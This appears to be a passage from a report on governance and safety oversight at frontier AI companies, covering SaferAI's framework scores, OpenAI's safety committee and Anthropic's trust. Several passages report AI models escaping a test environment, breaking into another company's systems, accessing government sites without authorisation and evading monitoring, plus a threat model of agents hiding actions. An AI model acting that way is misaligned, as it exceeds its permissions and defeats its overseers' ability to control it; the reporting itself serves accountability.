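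Most of this research also concerns ordinary workplace injuries, which happen often enough for researchers to count them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that the shuttle programme had effective safety practices on the shop floor, but found its system for managing risks to the whole vehicle badly flawed. A frontier developer could similarly have satisfied staff and an excellent record of office safety while misjudging a dangerous model. The surveys reasonably support the idea that culture affects whether people follow rules and speak up, but they provide little direct evidence that it prevents catastrophes.

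### Power, money and complexity

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey argues that talk of safety culture tends to hide who has power. She says organisations often reduce culture to the attitudes of individuals, especially those with the least authority, and leave out conflicts of interest and inequality. On this view, Rocha's request for pictures failed because people with more authority refused it, not because of his attitude. If a company's leaders call such a failure cultural, they can order training for everyone else and keep control of the budget, the deadline and the final decision.

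Much of NASA's history supports her. After Challenger, an official commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office in 1986 but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at the agency's centres still relied on funding from the programmes they checked, and a programme could decide how much safety work to "buy". Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but it was still in place when Columbia was lost.

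Ham and her colleagues had the power to decide, but they used it as they did because many safe landings had convinced them that foam was harmless. They never found out how hard it would be to get the pictures. Giving engineers more authority would have produced the pictures in January 2003, but it would have made less difference in the preceding years, when many engineers also believed that foam was harmless.

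Charles Perrow, another sociologist, doubted that good organisation could make every technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to stop it. Extra safeguards can add to the danger by making the system more complicated. Such a system also needs strict central control to respond quickly and local freedom to deal with surprises, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. He concluded that society should give up technologies like nuclear power.

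High-reliability researchers replied by studying organisations that run dangerous technologies with few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how aircraft carriers shift between strict hierarchy and local judgement. When flying is intense, authority moves to the people with the relevant expertise, and even junior crew on deck can halt operations if they see a danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its leaders encourage dissent, and when nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers must critically examine it themselves.

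These examples show that complex and dangerous work can go well for a long time, but researchers picked many of them because of their good records. The Navy's submarine safety programme was also relatively free of budget pressure, unlike a company competing to release AI models. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had an outstanding public safety record. He found a series of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's theory better.

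Columbia is a poor example of Perrow's kind of accident. The foam had come off many times, analysts saw the strike within a day, and managers then had two weeks to act. The investigators thought neither theory fully explained the loss. Perrow's argument could still apply to AI systems that interact faster than people can follow. If it does, even an excellent culture would not make such systems safe, and the important decision would be whether to build or connect them at all.

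The investigators considered changes to NASA's policies and procedures but judged them too limited on their own. They recommended reorganising NASA so that an independent technical authority, rather than the managers responsible for cost and schedule, would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide when to waive them. Under that arrangement, managers could still have believed, as Ham did, that foam was harmless, but they could not have waived the debris rule themselves.

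## What twelve AI companies promise in their safety frameworks

Few AI companies' safety frameworks include anything like the independent authority that the Columbia investigators recommended. In a study that SaferAI first published in December 2025 and later revised, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

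The criteria come from the risk management model of Campos and colleagues, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. A company gets 0 on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject, 25 per cent for partial treatment, 75 per cent for substantial detail and 100 per cent for text that could hardly be better. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance count equally towards the total. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. Stelling and colleagues expected low scores because they chose a standard that other dangerous industries took decades to reach.

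### Adoption or invention

Scores on governance alone ran from 7 per cent for Cohere to 49 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve would score 75 per cent on governance but only 39 per cent on risk analysis, where companies define how much risk they accept and how they will measure it. They suggest that governance is weak because AI companies haven't adopted existing practices, since banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to run a risk committee or an internal audit unit. Good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet.

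The scores fit this reading. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all fell below the median on governance, although companies of that size can surely learn how a board committee works. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that is not among the leading developers, scored 38 per cent. But a company with less capable models is also under less pressure to carry out what it writes, so an ambitious promise is easier to make.

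G42's result also needs some caution because, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, SaferAI helped to write the company's framework. Without G42, the best possible combination would fall from 75 to about 70 per cent and the median from 20 to 18, so the gap remains.

The 75 per cent is also limited evidence, because it shows only that at least one company has written each promise down. NASA's independent safety office looked sound on paper too. An AI company could quickly treble its score by copying its rivals' best paragraphs, without changing its executives or the decisions they make.

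### What counts towards the governance score

Decision-making makes up 25 per cent of the governance score. Advice and challenge, audit, and oversight make up 20 per cent each, culture 10 per cent and transparency 5 per cent. Governance is a quarter of a company's overall score, so oversight, culture and transparency together make up less than 9 per cent of it.

Half of the oversight score depends on whether the board has a committee that oversees risk, and half on whether a body outside the board does. The culture score has three equal parts: tone from the top, risk culture (SaferAI's term for safety culture) and speak-up culture. Transparency also has three: whether the company tells the public about its risks, whether it describes its governance structure, and whether it shares information with governments and other companies.

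| Company | Governance (%) | Oversight (%) | Culture (%) | Transparency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 50 | 63 | 72 |
| G42 | 38 | 0 | 47 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 45 | 20 | 53 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 5 | 32 | 58 |
| NVIDIA | 23 | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Amazon | 21 | 0 | 17 | 67 |
| Naver | 18 | 45 | 8 | 32 |
| xAI | 16 | 0 | 58 | 37 |
| Meta | 15 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 5 | 12 | 28 |
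| Magic | 10 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| Cohere | 7 | 0 | 7 | 28 |

Nine of the twelve companies scored 5 per cent or less on oversight. Most frameworks leave the final decision on a release to the chief executive or other senior managers and give the board no stated role in it.

OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and demand reports. The full board can also overturn a decision or order a different one. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90 per cent, for writing that the board or the risk management committee makes the final decision. Anthropic scored 25 per cent because its board has no risk committee, though its directors approve changes to the policy and receive test reports.

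On the other half of the oversight score, Anthropic earned 75 per cent for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that the company consults on policy changes and informs about releases. Google DeepMind earned 10 per cent for referring to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the other ten companies scored zero.

Half of Naver's governance score of 18 comes largely from one sentence about a board committee. Naver scored 90 per cent for the committee and 0 for any other oversight body, an average of 45 per cent. Oversight carries a fifth of the weight, so this adds 9 points to the governance score. Without those points, Naver would drop from seventh place to eleventh. Readers can't tell from that sentence whether the committee's members understand AI, are independent of management, or meet before or after a release.

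By the same arithmetic, Anthropic scores 50 per cent on oversight without a risk committee and OpenAI scores 45 per cent with one, because SaferAI gives both kinds of body equal weight. That weighting is hard to defend given the wording of the two frameworks. OpenAI described a board that can reverse a release, whereas Anthropic described a trust that it would consult and inform. If the board committee counted for three quarters of the oversight score, OpenAI would get about 68 per cent and Anthropic about 38.

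### Drills, hotlines and organisation charts

NVIDIA scored highest for risk culture, at 75 per cent. It promised to make risk awareness part of its engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early signs of danger, and hold "regular safety drills". An outsider could in principle check whether a company holds drills, which is true of few other items in this part of the assessment. OpenAI also promised safety drills in the first version of its framework, but later removed the promise.

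G42 and Anthropic scored highest on speak-up culture, with 90 per cent each. G42 promised that employees could report breaches anonymously and that it would deal with the reports promptly. Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to send complaints about the officer to the board. It promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not rule out retaliation. Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta and Naver scored 0.

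A company earns marks for tone from the top if its language clearly expresses a strong commitment to managing risk. Amazon, Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored highest, at 50 per cent. xAI earned its mark partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Such statements are a poor guide to what leaders will do when safety costs them money, and NASA's safety posters and Boeing's Speak Up programme would probably have earned marks here too.

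Microsoft gave the fullest account of its own governance and scored 90 per cent. It explained how its framework fits into the running of the wider company, including independent internal audit, and promised to review the framework every six months. Google DeepMind, xAI, Cohere and Magic scored 10 per cent. On sharing information with governments and competitors, Microsoft scored 10 per cent, while Anthropic and G42 scored 90 per cent. Anthropic, for example, promised to notify an American government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection.

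Being free to check a company's claims helps outsiders more than descriptions of its committees and contacts. Under risk treatment, SaferAI rates whether each company promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. All twelve companies scored 0. In the earlier hacking test example, an outside tester who was free to publish could have revealed the higher score.

Promises of outside audits were more common but often narrow. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that staff had filed every report on time without checking whether the safeguards worked. G42 promised annual compliance audits. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, did not mention internal audit.

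### Promises that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened

Both companies revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the old and new wording. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. In the August version, it wrote only that it "may" give such experts or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify".

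xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in the draft. Its model Grok 4, released in July between the two versions, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The sequence does not prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a company that can rewrite a limit after passing it has not bound itself to much.

Google DeepMind made subtler changes in version 3.0 of its framework, released in September 2025. Version 2.0 named three internal councils involved in risk decisions. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders no longer know whom to hold responsible. Version 2.0 also had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers instead to "historical rates", which lets the company choose the period and the multiple.

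Google DeepMind had also promised to keep revising its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, as testers found new weaknesses. It now writes that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". A new provision lets the company consider how much risk a release would add compared with competitors' models. Under such a rule, one careless release by a rival makes the next company's release look less dangerous, so standards can fall across the industry even if no company decides to lower them.

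Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework commits the company to fewer definite actions than before, but it covers many dangers. Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four areas of risk on SaferAI's list, including harmful manipulation.

A company may weaken the wording of its framework without weakening its practice. It may tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or find that an early promise was badly designed. Stelling and colleagues object mainly that the revisions came without a clear justification, so outsiders could not tell which had happened. Anthropic at least explained its reasoning at length when it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its policy.

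The scores also involve judgement. Several researchers checked each other's marks and published their reasons, so readers can dispute the scores. Even so, the study's company summaries count the three councils among Google DeepMind's strengths, although version 3.0 of its framework no longer names them.

### Scores and conduct

SaferAI's method can overrate a company that makes promises and doesn't keep them. xAI scored 75 per cent for promising to tell the public about its risks. But despite its commitment to share test results, it had released Grok 4 without a model card, the report in which developers normally publish them. The method also measures whether a promise exists, not whether it is adequate. A company can define a danger threshold precisely but set it far too high, or hire an auditor who knows too little to find problems.

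Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better for helping companies learn than for holding them to account.

The scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI scored OpenAI's April 2025 framework, xAI's August 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and Anthropic's version 2.2. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so its 2025 scores are not a current ranking.

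The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent assessment that looks beyond the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. It covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June, so it includes the changes in version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Seven outside experts graded the companies using public documents, news reports and a survey, which five of the nine answered. The governance grade depends on a company's legal structure, how open and thorough its whistleblowing policy is, and how it has treated staff who raised concerns.

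Anthropic got a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai failed. The institute also graded safety frameworks separately, but it used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, so agreement between those grades and SaferAI's scores would be little evidence that the scores are right. The governance grade is a better test because it draws on different material.

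The two assessments agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but they disagree about xAI. SaferAI gave xAI 58 per cent for culture, the second-highest score in its study, because the company's framework includes passages on whistleblower protection and a possible survey of employees. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and its reviewers noted that the company had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. The institute's evidence is more recent, so some of the difference may reflect changes at xAI. But a reader who relied on the framework alone would have thought far too well of the company.

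Meta scored 0 on speak-up culture in SaferAI's study because its framework did not mention the subject. Meta did have a whistleblowing policy, and the institute rated its quality as reasonable. The reviewers still marked Meta down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies.

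The institute's findings on the power to stop a release are similar to SaferAI's. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives, and reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over such decisions. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and what they do.

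The institute's grades also have weaknesses. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute had to assume that official company reports were truthful. It acknowledges that its focus on what outsiders can observe may undervalue safety culture. Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret thin evidence. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. As with the falling number of safety reports at Boeing, the lack of reports could mean either that there were few problems or that people weren't reporting them.

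## OpenAI's board and its power to stop a release

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit, and the non-profit's directors controlled the business that made ChatGPT. They had the legal right to replace Altman, and they owed their duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

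Altman's dismissal lasted four days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered him a job. Investors also pressed for his return. He came back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

### What the directors said they had not been told

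Helen Toner, a director who had voted for the dismissal, gave a fuller account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

In May 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who left after the dismissal, testified about her concerns over Altman's candour. A former employee said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Both accounts appear in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees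 testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). According to AI Directory, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had falsely told her a new model did not need a safety board's review.

The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, as KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The case was about the charity, so the verdict did not settle how well Altman had kept his directors informed.

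OpenAI had already commissioned a review of Altman's dismissal from the law firm WilmerHale, which finished it in March 2024. The review found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, rather than because of concern about AI safety. According to OpenAI's published summary, the directors acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not make his removal necessary, and they moved quickly and without a full inquiry. However, a board that no longer believes what its chief executive says also has a safety problem, even if no particular model worries it, because most of its information comes from management.

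Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that the board's legal power was not enough. They wrote that a company's own governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments had to regulate. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dismissal, rejected their account. His board treated the episode mainly as a failure of process, and responded by adding directors, tightening its conflict-of-interest policy and setting up a whistleblower hotline.

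Both lessons have some merit. A slower and better explained dismissal might have kept more of the staff on the directors' side. But no procedure could have obliged employees to stay or investors to keep funding the company without Altman. Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy way to stop a model's release. Directors who object to one release need a way to hold it back without removing the company's leadership.

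### Who decides on a release

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*, so he helped to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and it became an independent oversight body. The Decoder listed its members as Zico Kolter, the chair and a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

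The committee is the last step in a process set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. Altman, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and require reports from management, and the framework allows the full board to reverse the decision.

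In the three lines model's terms, the advisory group is a second line that can advise and challenge but cannot block a release. Its members work for the executive they advise. If they recommend a delay and Altman disagrees, OpenAI releases the model unless someone on the board intervenes. The framework dates from April 2025, and the committee's power to stop a release comes from two agreements OpenAI made six months later.

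### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the equity. OpenAI had first proposed ending the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

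The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it operates, supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for written commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the more detailed version.

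The foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake that would not normally let it choose the directors, but its special Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint them. It can also remove them, though the California text does not call that power "sole", which leaves open whether anyone else shares it. The foundation keeps its control as long as it holds the Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up.

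On safety and security, the company's directors and the members of the Safety and Security Committee may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is unusually strict, because Delaware law ordinarily gives directors broad freedom over commercial risks, as the Boeing cases showed.

The committee belongs to the foundation, and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. In the earlier example of the hacking test, a committee with these powers could hold the model back without proving that the engineer's unofficial score counted.

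The foundation must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need the state's consent. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Senior company managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

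The public text does not define "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or the 2024 board resolution that first set out the committee's powers. The agreement mentions halting a release but not halting a training run. The approval right may cover training, since the committee oversees both development and deployment, but outsiders cannot check. This uncertainty matters more as models become dangerous before release, for instance because they can attack other systems during testing.

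Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that it was unusual for a minority owner to oversee a company in this way, and that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy non-profit that has often criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could matter a great deal if directors took them seriously, or be just "words on paper".

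### Directors on both sides of the table

The agreements put the foundation in charge of the company, but the two boards share most of their members. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. He may attend all of that board's meetings as an observer and receives all the information its members regularly get.

The overlap weakens the foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. If the foundation's directors concluded that the company's board was neglecting safety, they would have to act against a board on which most of them sat. They also have two sets of duties, which should not conflict on safety questions because both boards may then consider only the mission. That rule does not cover most other decisions, and a director who has just approved a sales plan for a new model may find it hard to disregard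 the plan when the committee meets. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considered the settlement better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly to hand out grants.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics that includes Calvin, found further ties. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and their companies are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. The California agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. OpenAI meets a narrow definition of independence because Altman is the only director who works for the company, but the critics argue that most directors have business interests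 that could affect their judgement. The agreement also requires yearly training for members of both boards on their separate duties, and the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide that training.

OpenAI had promised California and Delaware that, within a year, a second director would serve on the foundation's board but not the company's. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano. The California text uses the phrase "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board when OpenAI signed, but Delaware's version has no such limit. Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

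Few people know the technical subject better than Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop the now standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and later founded a research non-profit and evaluated models for the American government. He is also a former OpenAI employee, which makes him somewhat less independent. He remains with the government as an adviser, but in that role he will take no part in model evaluations or in anything to do with OpenAI.

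Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs. He thought AI systems might soon automate AI research, with each generation speeding up work on the next. Companies also train AI agents to maximise reward, which could lead the agents to evade human control and hide their actions. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believed OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it "rises to the occasion".

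Taylor said that Christiano's technical judgement and government experience would strengthen the board's oversight. Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. If the other members from 2025 all remained, his arrival gave the committee five members, three of whom also sat on the company's board.

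### Part-time members and full-time managers

Five part-time directors have to understand the work of about 200 safety staff, a figure Kolter gave at the Musk trial (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Management briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and Kolter sees what the company's directors see. Boeing's directors had no such arrangement before the 737 MAX crashes. But the managers whose decisions the committee reviews also supply the committee's information, and Kolter's access to the company board's papers helps only if bad news has reached that board.

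The agreement offers a way round this by requiring the company to give the foundation any staff, models and research access it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could use this right to have its own analysts rerun a test or read the logs behind a summary. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the foundation worked on oversight of the company, although the foundation had hired several people to give away money. When asked at the trial whether the non-profit had its own staff for safety research, Taylor described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

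Taylor was answering a question about research, and the committee does not need a laboratory. But an analyst whose pay and promotion depend on the company is in a poor position to tell the committee that the company is wrong, even if company staff give its members all the help they want.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some staff had noticed earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. That question is more important than who oversees the investigation, because the committee can use its power to prevent an accident only if it hears of the danger beforehand.

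### Two delays and a missing committee

In November 2025, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a model until it had met certain conditions. He declined to say whether this had ever happened, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Six months later, he testified under oath that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said the committee's requests for more information before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company.

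His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has real influence. It shows that members review models before release and ask questions that take time to answer. He did not say which models they delayed, for how long or over what danger, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee caught something serious or waited a few days for a missing document. He also used the word "requested", although the committee can give orders. Managers may have agreed to its requests because they knew it could insist, or because it asked only for things they were willing to give. As far as the public record shows, the committee has not overruled an executive who wanted to go ahead with a release.

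OpenAI made several larger decisions to slow down later in 2026. On 7 August it determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. Its largest planned training run and much of the work involving Astra were still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. OpenAI's framework had committed it to doing so at the Critical level.

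The pause was brief and limited in scope. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

Not For Private Gain points out that the Preparedness Framework did not specify what safeguards would be "sufficient" for a Critical model, because OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level. The company therefore chose, tested and approved the safeguards within a few weeks. Some results were encouraging. In a test that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of doing their assigned task, Astra never tried to do so, while the previous model had tried in 56 per cent of cases. But OpenAI's *Safety overview*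 (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes escape the company's monitoring when testers instructed it to, and that its written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misconduct.

Deciding whether to release a model with that mixture of results requires judgement, and the attorneys general gave the committee its power for such cases. Yet OpenAI did not mention the committee in any of its three statements. Christiano was appointed six days after the release, so he was not yet a member when OpenAI made the decision.

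In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it announced that it would hold back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Associated Press attributed the decision to researchers' concerns, while CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) cited internal testing, and neither credited the committee.

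These decisions are good evidence about OpenAI's managers. They publicly accepted expensive delays, and their staff could see that a safety concern had stopped a product. Altman presented the August slowdown as keeping an old promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that he wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' capabilities outpaced work on safety. OpenAI was also under strong outside pressure. It had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and it announced the decision on GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

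These delays are much weaker evidence of the board's influence. The committee may have pressed for every one of them in private. Managers may also have held models back because they expected the committee to object, so that it never had to use its power. Or the committee may have had little to do with the delays. The difference will matter when managers want to release a model and the committee does not, because the public record contains no example of that disagreement.

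Critics also worry about which promises OpenAI would keep under pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new laws in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of the Preparedness Framework because it omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level and applies mostly to released models. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. The August pause supports OpenAI's position, because the company did stop some work when it thought a model might be Critical. But that commitment was voluntary, and OpenAI said during the pause that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

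OpenAI could answer some of these questions without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in its first annual report on the mission when the committee had delayed or stopped a release, what staff the committee had, and how it had learned of incidents. The critics also wanted assurance that the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. Kolter had already given the number of formal delay requests in open court, so confidentiality is a weak reason not to publish at least that figure every year.

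## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock market listing

OpenAI's foundation chooses the company's directors, but the two boards share most of their members. Anthropic gave a similar power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors.

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic's directors now also answer to public shareholders, and the listing gave its founders new voting rights that limit what the trust controls.

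### The trustees and their directors

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and its directors must also consider the people the company affects. Shareholders normally elect the directors of such a company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the standard public benefit corporation structure. The trust holds special Class T stock, which lets it elect directors but gives it no share of the profits. Its power grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money.

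Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that trustees can serve any number of one-year terms.

One of the Trust's five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

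The trust has used its power to appoint directors. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust's other appointees by early October were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trust had not yet replaced him.

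With one seat empty, the trust no longer had a majority. The board had three directors from the trust and three others: the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the board's chair; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

### The votes after the listing

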